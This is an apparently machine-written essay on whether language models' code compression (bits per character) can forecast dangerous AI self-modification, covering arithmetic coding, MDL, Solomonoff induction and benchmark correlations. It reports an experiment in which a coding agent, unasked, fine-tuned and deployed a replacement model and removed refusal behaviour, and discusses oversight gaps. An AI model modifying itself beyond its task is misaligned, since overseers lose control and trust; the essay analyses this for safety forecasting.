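# Does a language model's compression of code forecast dangerous self-modification?

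## What code compression measures and what it is asked to predict

Given the start of a file, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The better these predictions are, the fewer bits a computer needs to store the file with the model's help. Code compression is how much a model's predictions shrink program source code. Measuring it takes little compute and requires no exam questions or graders.

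AI systems consist largely of software, so a system that can write software might rewrite its own. The proposal is therefore to track how well each new model compresses code it has never seen, and to treat a fall in the bits it needs per character as an early warning of dangerous self-modification. Self-modification is dangerous here when an AI system changes itself or its successors in ways that people fail to control.

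The proposal is to measure how well a language model compresses code and use the result to forecast dangerous self-modification. The measurement already exists, but the forecast is harder to support. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* ranks models on text from the past week or two, including new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that no released model can have been trained on it. In its November 2026 table, Google's gemma-4-31B compressed new Python code to 4.734% of its original size, compared with 6.653% for Meta's Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. The leaderboard's makers present it as a test of language modelling and make no claim about self-modification.

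### From loss to compression ratio

Models read text as tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces by splitting the text into chunks such as a whole word, a few letters or a run of spaces. The model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of three. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Pre-training reduces the average loss per token, called the cross-entropy loss. A standard technique called arithmetic coding can use the model's probabilities to compress a file to almost exactly its total loss in bits, so a lower loss means a smaller compressed file.

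Three other units express the same performance. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token and can be interpreted as the number of equally likely options the model is effectively choosing among. Bits per character (BPC) is the total loss in bits divided by the number of characters. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size.

A model with a loss of 0.7 nats per token has a perplexity of e^0.7, or 2.01, so it is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Dividing 0.7 by ln 2 gives 1.01 bits per token. If the file averages 3.5 characters per token, that is about 0.29 bits per character (BPC). Plain text uses 8 bits per character, so the compression ratio is about 28, and a file of 3,500 characters shrinks to about 126 bytes. The leaderboard's 4.734% for gemma-4-31B is equivalent to 0.38 bits per byte and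 a ratio of 21, and Llama-2-7b's 6.653% is equivalent to 0.53 bits per byte and a ratio of 15. Bits per byte and BPC are equal for ordinary source code, where one character takes one byte. None of these figures includes the size of the model itself, which a strict accounting would add.

Perplexity is unsuitable for comparing models from different developers. Two models that give exactly the same probability to the same 3,500-character file will have different perplexities if their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens.

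| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Loss, nats per token | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 2.01 | 1.65 |
| Total bits | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Bits per character | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Compression ratio | 28 | 28 |

Model B looks much better on perplexity only because it spreads the same total number of bits over more tokens. BPC correctly gives the two models the same score, because the number of characters in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a comparison of tokenizer designs, uses bits per byte for this reason and notes that perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

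The distortion can be large. In *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs*, Nouri (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia text twice, changing only the rule by which the tokenizer merges characters into tokens. Test perplexity fell 12%, from 323.71 to 283.85, while bits per character fell less than 1%, from 3.5915 to 3.5580. The difference arises partly because perplexity is exponential in the loss, which magnifies small changes, and partly because the new tokenizer splits the text into slightly more tokens. Nouri ran each setting once, so the 1% might be noise, but the mismatch between the two measures would remain.

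### What the number leaves in and leaves out

BPC lets us compare models that use different tokenizers, but the tokenizer still affects the score. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits to encode because there are more to choose from, but each file contains fewer tokens. These two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so some models start with an advantage that has nothing to do with learning.

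They also tested trained models, which other researchers had built with the same network design and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and the score was −0.22 on MBPP and −0.28 on HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems (−1 would be a perfect relation). These models had only about a billion parameters, and their scores varied little more than they would between repeat runs, so the result is little evidence of how bits per byte would compare a weak model with a strong one. It does weaken the case for alarm over a small difference between two similar models.

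A deeper reason for the mismatch is that a coding test checks whether a program works, while BPC measures how many bits per character a model needs to encode the exact text of one particular file, including variable names and comments. Many different programs pass the same tests, so two models may be equally likely to produce a working program but need different numbers of bits to encode that file. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that if only the true distribution over exact texts earns the best score, the score must depend on wording as well as outcome.

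Compression scores also depend on how they are measured. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* gave the compression measure much of its standing, collected 98 million characters of recent GitHub code, mostly Python. They gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, because a model that sees more of a file predicts the rest better. They tested only base models, which have been pre-trained on text and code but have not gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a model into an assistant or an agent. Fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text, only structured exchanges of queries and responses, so their bits per character (BPC) on a GitHub file means something different. Nearly all the products people use run on post-trained models.

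### Three things a system can modify

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and a scaffold, which is the software around the model: prompts, memory, tools and the logic that decides what runs when. They reserve the term self-improvement for lasting changes that the system's own activity causes. Notes that an agent keeps during one task and then discards do not qualify, and neither does better output by itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) excludes systems that only revise their own drafts, and also AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms for a given task, because the agent doing the work does not change.

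Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own scaffold, its weights, or the code that trains its successor.

The scaffold is the easiest part for an agent to change. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that edit their own code, including the part that governs how they improve. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) hypothesize that rewriting tools, tests and the way tasks are broken down can widen the range of changes open to an agent while its model stays frozen. They conclude that audits should track the scaffold as well as the model. This is a problem for the compression signal because BPC is a property of the weights and their tokenizer, so an agent could rewrite its entire scaffold without changing its BPC.

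Changing weights takes more computing power and more access, but an agent did it in a recent experiment. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, a coding agent received a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train or replace any model, it fine-tuned the one behind the application it was maintaining and deployed the new version. That model also powered future instances of the agent.

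Commercial effort goes into the successor's training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test that the company repeats with each release. Claude, its model, receives a training script for a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster script must pass the tests of correctness that the original passed. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions against treating these figures as speedups of real training, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has. But the test is fairly close to Claude's daily work at the company, where it wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026.

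### When a modification is dangerous

None of these changes is inherently harmful. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in its own tools has modified itself. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an Axios explainer, similarly writes that researchers fear what follows if AI builds better versions of itself without human control, rather than the-self-improvement itself. A modification becomes dangerous when it escapes review, removes a safeguard, or raises capability faster than people can check the results.

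Irregular's experiments are relevant to two of these. The agent replaced a model without being asked, and the researchers showed that training started by an agent can remove a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. A developer who tested the original model and didn't know about the swap would be relying on a safeguard that no longer existed.

Speed can be a problem even if no model misbehaves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and decisions than people can review. It can also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with checking. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, but a retrospective analysis found that an automated reviewer would have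 caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. The company is more worried that small faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

### Four links from compression to harm

For a fall in BPC to warn of any of this, four claims have to hold.

1. Models that compress code better also write better programs. This link has the most evidence. Huang and colleagues found a nearly straight line between BPC and coding scores across released base models, although *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) favours a logarithmic curve.
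2. Models that write better programs are better at modifying AI systems. Much of that work is programming, but someone still has to decide what is worth changing. Anthropic finds that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment and falls well short of them in choosing goals.
3. Systems that can modify themselves do so. This depends heavily on surroundings: whether the agent has access to weights, training tools and a route to deployment, as it had in Irregular's tests.
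4. The modifications do harm. Here the outcome turns on who reviews the changes, how quickly, and with what power to undo them.

The correlation between the two ends of a chain like this falls quickly, even when each link is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each link were a linear relation with a correlation of 0.9, and that nothing else connected the two ends. Compression would then correlate with harm at 0.66, the product of the links' correlations, and would account for about 43% of the variation. The real correlation is probably lower, because the last two links depend on permissions and procedures. A company can install the same model in a sealed test environment or give it write access to its own training code without changing its BPC.

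No published study appears to test the whole chain from code compression to dangerous self-modification, or even to measure both code compression and self-modification in the same set of models. The nearest work is *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which measures how many bits a model and its tools together need to encode data. On text written backwards, a system needed 2.877 bits per byte without help and 0.742 with a tool that reverses text. Extending BPC in this way could account for the scaffold, which ordinary BPC ignores, but it would still measure what a system can predict, not whether the system changes itself.

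### What a useful warning must do

A warning measure has to change before the danger arrives, rank models in the right order, take little compute, and be hard to game. Compression best meets the compute requirement. Huang and colleagues found, on general web text, that the correlation between BPC and test scores stopped getting stronger at around 3 million characters, which anyone who can run the model can easily process.

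A developer can also measure BPC during pre-training, before the model is made into an agent or released to customers. This measurement does not reflect anything post-training adds.

Compression is a less certain guide to which model programs better. On the Uncheatable Eval table, Spark-X2.6-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, compresses new Python code to 4.924% of its size, while gemma-3-27b-pt, with 27 billion, compresses it to 5.176%. On BBC news the order reverses, with Spark at 9.257% and gemma at 7.698%. The smaller model's developers probably trained it on data rich in code. That may have made it the better programmer, or only good at predicting what GitHub files look like, and we can't tell which from the compression figure.

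If code compression is used as a danger signal, developers have a reason to make their models look weak. On leaderboards, developers instead want their models to look strong, and fresh text is a good defence against that. To make a model look weak, developers could report the BPC of a fine-tuned version, which compresses ordinary files poorly, or measure with a short context. Outsiders could not easily catch them, because calculating BPC requires the model's probabilities for a given text, and the leading companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

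It is also unclear what change in BPC should trigger a warning. BPC tends to fall from one generation of models to the next, so a fall is normal, and nobody has identified a value at which self-modification becomes feasible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, want concrete, observable triggers, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. They regard how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they prefer combining several imperfect signals to relying on one. Chan and colleagues likewise hold that no single metric tracks the automation of AI research or its effects. On that view, compression could at most be one inexpensive measure among several, and it would have to add something that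 direct tests of coding and research do not already supply.

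## What compression theory says about the ability to write programs

Compression theory bears on the first link, the claim that models which compress code better also write better programs. The theory includes a theorem that a good predictor is a good compressor, which makes BPC a sound measure of prediction. Its argument that a good compressor is intelligent is much looser. Inferring programming ability from prediction requires further premises, some of which are weak when the text is code.

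### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding represents a whole file as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it. The encoder keeps the share of the symbol that comes first, divides that share in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the file. The interval shrinks more at each step when the model gave the symbol a lower probability.

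In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) encode the word AIXI as an example, using an alphabet of three symbols, A, I and X.

| Next symbol | Model's probability | Interval that remains | Bits (−log2 of the probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 1.2 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.7 |
| X | 0.35 | 0.2655 to 0.36 | 1.5 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.3222 to 0.3411 | 2.3 |
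| Whole word | 0.0189 | 0.3222 to 0.3411 | 5.7 |

The last interval has a width of 0.0189, the product of the four probabilities. The encoder identifies a number inside it by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper, until the remaining piece lies entirely inside the 0.0189-wide interval. This takes seven halvings and gives the code 0101010. The decoder runs the same model, finds that the number lies between 0 and 0.45, writes A, and recovers the other symbols in the same way.

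Each bit halves the interval, so reaching a width of w takes about −log2 w bits. The width is the product of the symbols' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the code length is the sum of −log2 of each probability, which is 5.7 bits here. Rounding up and adding at most one bit gives the seven bits. This overhead occurs only once per file, so it is negligible in a file of 1,000 tokens.

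Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. It also compressed photographs to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%, better than PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), formats designed for images and sound. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) A small model trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. A model can therefore score well on one kind of data because it was trained on similar data, as well as because it is good at finding patterns in general.

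The theorem covers prediction of existing text, but writing a program means generating new text. Delétang and colleagues see "no strong guarantee" that a good compression rate leads to good output in that case. Small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own words.

### Whether to count the model

Chinchilla's 8.3% compression rate leaves out about 140 gigabytes of weights, which the decoder also needs. With the weights included, the compressed file is 140 times the size of the original. The omission matters because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of the compression may come from memorized text.

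The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. In its earliest version, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, the best hypothesis H for data D minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this two-part code with curves drawn through scattered points. A complicated enough curve passes through every point, which makes L(D|H) tiny, but its many coefficients make L(H) large, and it usually predicts new points badly. A fairly simple curve with small errors minimizes the sum.

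L(D|H) is the arithmetic code length, −log2 P(D|H). L(H) has no such natural definition, because a hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. Writing out every weight, the obvious choice for a neural network, uses far more bits than necessary.

The prequential code transmits the data without describing the model's weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained model, and both sides train on that batch. The sender then encodes the second batch with the improved model, and so on. Both end up with the same trained model. The total code length is the sum of the model's losses on each batch, measured before it trains on that batch.

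Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared ways of encoding the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits. The uncompressed labels take 199,000 bits. A two-part code that writes out a network's weights in full takes more than 8.6 million bits, and a prequential code takes 4,100. They also tried random labels, which a network can memorize perfectly under ordinary training. When training instead minimized the total code length, including the weights, the total settled at the length of the uncompressed labels, and the weights held no information.

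Language models can therefore have short descriptions despite their size. When a developer trains a model in one pass over its data, the summed training loss is a prequential code length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the loss curve this way to estimate how much information a model has absorbed. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) similarly measures what a model learns when it adapts to a new task.

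Researchers usually report BPC without counting the size of the model. Huang and colleagues justify this by saying that the size of the weights becomes negligible over enough data, but the amount required is large. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calculates that an extra terabyte of model that saves 0.01 bits per byte offsets its own size only after about 800 terabytes of text. By the same arithmetic, at two bytes per weight, gemma-4-31B would have to compress about 2.5 terabytes of Python before its advantage over Llama-2-7b offset its extra weights.

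A better justification for leaving out the model's size is that MDL counts it to keep memorization from helping, and testing on code written after training also does this. Such a test is enough for a warning measure. The result is a sound estimate of how well a model predicts new files of the same kind, though it is no longer the total that MDL minimizes.

### From the shortest program to intelligence

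The argument that compression amounts to intelligence starts from the best possible compression of a piece of data, which is the shortest program that prints it and stops. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A very short loop can print ten thousand digits that repeat 0001, but ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no program shorter than one that contains the tosses themselves. Changing the programming language alters the length by at most a constant, which matters little for long data. Any regularity in the data can shorten the program, so finding the shortest program means finding every regularity.

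The next premise is that ideal compression and ideal prediction are the same thing. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that combines the forecasts of all possible programs and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If S(x) is the probability this mixture gives to data x, and q is any other computable predictor whose program is ℓ(q) bits long, then

−log2 S(x) ≤ −log2 q(x) + ℓ(q).

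Solomonoff's predictor needs at most a fixed number of bits more than a rival does, and that number is the length of the rival's program. If the program is 10,000 bits long and the file has ten million characters, the excess is at most 0.001 bits per character.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist and one of Delétang's co-authors, argues that an agent that can predict the results of its actions can choose the one that best serves its goals. The FAQ for his *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, also called the Hutter Prize, informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names compression and utility maximization as its two key ingredients.

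The conclusion is that compressed size measures intelligence, and Hutter funds a prize based on that idea. Entrants compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the size of the decompressor counts toward the total. According to Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character, in September 2024.

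The argument also applies to code. Suppose a model is predicting a test file, and the next item is the expected value of the twentieth Fibonacci number. A model that can work out the answer puts nearly all its probability on 6765, which saves several bits over a model that has learned only what test files look like and has to spread its probability over many numbers. Some of the bits in any program depend on what the program does, and only a model that can work out some of that behavior can save them.

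The contest is also evidence against taking the conclusion to mean that any strong compressor can write programs. Its winning programs combine many hand-built statistical predictors. They compress Wikipedia about ninefold but have no evident ability to converse, plan or write software. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* finds that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years, and attributes this to the rule that counts model size toward the compressed total, which excludes large networks. Defenders can reply that the theory is about ideal compression. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) claims that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. But a warning measure has to work for models that fall far short of the ideal, and the theory does not specify which abilities appear at which compression rate.

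### Three weak premises

Nobody can build an ideal compressor because, as Grünwald explains, no program can find the shortest program for every input. The usual reply is that models can be compared without one. Any working compressor gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, and comparing two models' bounds on the same file can show which model has found more structure in it.

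It is less clear that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't, and concludes in its subtitle that self-improvement is not near unless AI systems also build symbolic models. The papers disagree about whether a model favours short explanations. In the 2026 paper's small example, a program that prints 1 forever takes 3.6 bits and one with a more elaborate rule takes 20.4, so Solomonoff induction gives the simpler program more than 100,000 times as much weight. A predictor that doesn't favour short explanations loses the guarantee in the inequality above, but it could still be good at programming. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, whether or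 not the guarantee holds for it.

A more useful reply is that programs can take a long time to find. Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, because trying programs in order of length takes about 2^ℓ attempts to reach one of ℓ bits. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that methods that learn about a candidate only from its score have no general way around this. They need either knowledge of the program's structure or a great deal of search.

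A language model can shorten the search for a working program. If it gives a program probability p, sampling produces that program after 1/p attempts on average. This equals 2 to the power of the number of bits the model needs to encode the program, so each bit saved halves the expected number of attempts. This is the firmest theoretical connection between compressing code and writing it, but it applies only to the bits needed to encode a correct solution given the problem. Bits per character (BPC) is instead an average over all the text in files that other people have finished.

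Solomonoff's guarantee holds for any computable pattern, but BPC is also measured on human code, which is a small and peculiar part of the set of all programs. A model can lower its BPC on GitHub files by predicting the names people choose, the libraries they import, the licence notices they paste in and the mistakes they make. If programmers make a certain error in 5% of cases, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving that error a probability of 5%, and a model that put all its probability on the correct line would score worse.

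For this forecast, however, human code is close to the right test material. People wrote most of the software that trains and runs AI systems, largely in Python, so an agent that modifies itself works on files much like those in the test. A model also has to distinguish the contexts in which errors occur to predict them at the right rate, and further training might teach it to use that knowledge to avoid them. This argument is weaker for new methods, because skill at predicting ordinary repositories is at best indirect evidence that an agent could invent a new training algorithm.

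The last weak premise concerns action, since a compressor only outputs probabilities. Hutter himself names utility maximization as a separate ingredient. Even the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change serves its goal, gets that goal from its designer. The best reply is that a developer can easily add goals and actions with a prompt, some tools and post-training. If so, better prediction does increase what an agent could do once someone builds it. But the theory doesn't support the third link, from being able to self-modify to doing it.

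### One token in a thousand

Even for ordinary programming, averaging loss over tokens can hide a large difference in how likely two models are to write a working program. Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens has a mean loss of 0.7 nats, and one token, such as the choice between < and <=, decides whether the program works. One model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. The models are otherwise identical and get everything else right.

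The second model saves ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats, out of a total of 700, so its mean loss is 0.3% lower. At 3.5 characters per token, the gain is 0.0009 BPC, while the chance of producing a working program rises from 10% to 90%. The gap between gemma-4-31B and Llama-2-7b on new Python code is roughly 0.15 bits per byte, about 170 times as large. A model could also gain 0.0009 BPC by predicting comments slightly better, with no effect on whether its programs run.

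A large improvement in the chance of writing a correct program can save very few bits, even when the difficulty is spread over many tokens. With ten decisive tokens, raising the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the chance of getting all ten right from 35% to 90% but saves only about 1.4 bits in total. In general, multiplying the chance of success by k saves log2 k bits, however many tokens share the improvement. The longer the file, the less this saving changes its bits per character (BPC).

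Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a more extreme version for a broad class of transformers, the network design behind most language models. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some endless pattern correctly and with complete confidence at every length, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. They tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on a string of zeros and on the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, its losses on the two converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results were noisy, but the trend matched the proof.

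Average loss can also rank two models in the wrong order, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its mean loss is 0.50 nats. A second model is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident, and its mean loss is 0.70 nats. The second model answers more questions correctly but has the higher loss, because each confident error adds so much to the total.

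The case for BPC is that models rarely improve on one token at a time. Whatever helps a model choose correctly between < and <= probably helps it with many other tokens, in that file and elsewhere, and the average over millions of characters captures the shared improvement. That would explain why BPC tracks coding scores across released models as closely as Huang and colleagues found. But the relationship is empirical, and it may fail when training improves the choices that determine whether a program works without improving much else. Reinforcement learning on whether programs pass their tests could do this.

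Researchers could instead measure loss only on the tokens that matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does something similar for ambiguous sentences, calculating how much of a difference in perplexity comes from the few words that create or remove the ambiguity. In code, someone would first have to find the tokens that determine whether the program works, probably by changing them and running the tests. This extra work would make the measurement much less convenient, and the tests could score the model directly.

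### Writing a short program for data

A model can also compress data by writing a short program that prints it. This is easy to confuse with predicting source code, where the model is given a program and predicts its text. Here the model is given the data and has to find the program, which is closer to what Kolmogorov had in mind and tests program synthesis more directly.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with 74 numbers that mix arbitrary values with regular runs, such as one that climbs from 110 in steps of three. The numbers take 592 bits uncompressed, and gzip cannot shorten them. Encoding them with a language model's predictions takes 416 bits. The model predicts well within a run, but when one run ends and another starts at 156, encoding that single number takes 11 bits. A program that lists the arbitrary values and generates the runs takes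 320 bits.

The test asks a model for the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. Some sequences are 128-byte pieces of recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, and others are the outputs of random programs in a small language made for the purpose. A program counts as correct only if it reproduces the sequence exactly. Yoran and colleagues also compared the size of the correct programs with the size of the same data compressed by gzip. They trained the SeqCoder model in the table on a million pairs of synthetic programs and outputs.

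| Model | Correct on text | Correct on DNA | Correct on 8-bit audio | Correct on synthetic data | Size of correct synthetic programs relative to gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's scores on natural data overstate how well it compresses. Yoran and colleagues inspected samples of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama, and more than 95% of those for natural data simply contained the input and printed it back. For synthetic data, which they knew had a pattern, only 20% did so. Many errors were basic, such as repeating a character the wrong number of times. SeqCoder shows that training can teach a model to compress one family of patterns without the skill carrying over to others.

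The failures on natural data are hard to interpret, because no short program may exist that outputs a given 128 bytes of speech. The synthetic scores are more informative, but they describe models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published later scores, so the test provides no evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026.

Newer tests built on the same theory give mixed results. In SuperARC, a test from 2026, models must also find the pattern behind a sequence. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) reports SuperARC's central finding, that language models mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence". Hernández-Orallo attributes this partly to SuperARC's reliance on binary strings, which don't draw on models' cultural knowledge, and proposes a different test. In one example, the terms are Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the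 rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. An item's difficulty is the number of bits a small language model needs to encode the rule, given the visible terms, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens needed to carry out the rule.

Across twelve models, success rates were lower on items with longer description lengths in bits, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A 14-billion-parameter model could thus forecast which problems much stronger models would fail. This is evidence that description length is a good measure of difficulty for problems with known solutions. It does not show whether the models that predict GitHub files best also solve the hardest items.

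## Correlations between code compression and benchmark scores across released models

The simplest way to test the first link is to measure released models' BPC on code, give them all the same programming tests, and check whether BPC and test scores are correlated. The correlation is strong. But a warning requires judging one new model at a time, usually one that is better than its predecessors, and the evidence that BPC predicts scores is much weaker in that case.

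### Twenty-eight models and three Python tests

Huang and colleagues tested 28 base models on code. The models came from eight developers and ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose models, such as Meta's Llama 2, and nine were code specialists, such as DeepSeek-Coder. Each model predicted the same GitHub code, written between June and September 2023.

The programming score was an average over three sets of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, whose problems require data-science libraries. Average scores ranged from 8.5% for Falcon-7B to 52.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The correlation between BPC and the average score was −0.937. The root mean square error, roughly how far a typical model lies from the fitted straight line, was 4 percentage points.

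Of the three benchmarks, DS-1000 correlated most strongly with compression, at −0.946, compared with −0.916 for MBPP and −0.903 for HumanEval. Huang and colleagues think this is because popular Python repositories are mostly about data science and machine learning, so the files resemble the DS-1000 problems. This slightly strengthens the case for the forecast, since an AI system changing its own training would also edit machine-learning code.

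Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when the compressed text did not match the skill being tested, as when they compared general-knowledge scores with compression of GitHub code, or mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing programs, compression of a mixture of Python and mathematics papers fit the scores better than compression of either alone. Compression of training scripts and agent scaffolds would therefore probably give a better warning of self-modification than compression of a general sample of GitHub.

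Three separate random samples of web text gave BPC figures that differed by only about 0.002, so sampling noise does not limit the fit. The choice of models is a more serious restriction. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models because weak ones produce noisy scores, and they caution that the result may not hold for models in which an ability has not yet emerged. A warning about dangerous self-modification has to work at that stage, before models can do it reliably.

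### An alarm set from the fitted line

The paper plots the fitted line but does not give its equation. The calculations that follow are not in the paper, though anyone can repeat them from its table of 28 models. The least-squares line is

score = 102 − 241 × BPC.

A fall of 0.01 BPC goes with a gain of about 2.4 points. If extrapolated, the line reaches 100% at 0.009 BPC. At that rate, a file of 3,500 characters would shrink to 31 bits, the space that four characters take in plain text. No model could predict a programmer's comments and variable names that well, so the relationship must stop being linear long before that point.

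Models with nearly the same BPC can also differ widely in score. StarCoderBase scored 33.8% at 0.255 BPC, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 46.6% despite compressing slightly worse, at 0.262 BPC.

Suppose a regulator in 2024 had wanted to know about every model that scores above 45% and had only BPC to go on. The line predicts 45% at 0.237 BPC, so that is the natural place to set the alarm. The eight best compressors were these:

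| Model | BPC | Score the line predicts | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 0.225 | 48 | 52.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0.226 | 48 | 46.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 0.238 | 45 | 47.6 |
| Jamba-52B | 0.244 | 43 | 35.1 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.251 | 42 | 37.1 |
| StarCoderBase | 0.255 | 41 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.256 | 40 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.262 | 39 | 46.6 |

Four models scored above 45%, and the alarm catches two of them. It misses StarCoder2-15B by 0.001 BPC and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by much more. Raising the alarm's threshold to 0.262 BPC catches all four but also produces four false alarms. Of these, Qwen-72B fell just short of 45%, and the other three fell short by roughly eight to eleven points.

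The result is still useful if the alarm is used only to choose which models to test directly. It would have narrowed 28 candidates to eight with little effort. But the 0.262 threshold was chosen after the scores were known, and a regulator would not have those scores for a new model.

The fit is also worse among the stronger models. The correlation between BPC and score is −0.92 among the 14 models with the highest BPC, but −0.63 among the 14 with the lowest. The correlation drops partly because the better compressors span a narrower range of BPC, which weakens any correlation. But the typical error also grows, from 2.8 points in the weaker half to 4.9 in the stronger half, even when a separate line is fitted to each half. Bits per byte was nearly useless for ranking Schaeffer and Koyejo's billion-parameter models, which are a more extreme case of comparing models that are close together.

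### A curve instead of a line

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* ran several newer code models through the same kind of test and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. The paper suggests that the tests may be at fault, rather than the idea that compression tracks coding ability. A base model continues text, so when given a programming problem it may write "todo" and stop, or format its answer so that the grading software cannot find the code. On one set of problems, the grader could extract nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. Other models had seen question-and-answer data during pre-training, which inflated their scores.

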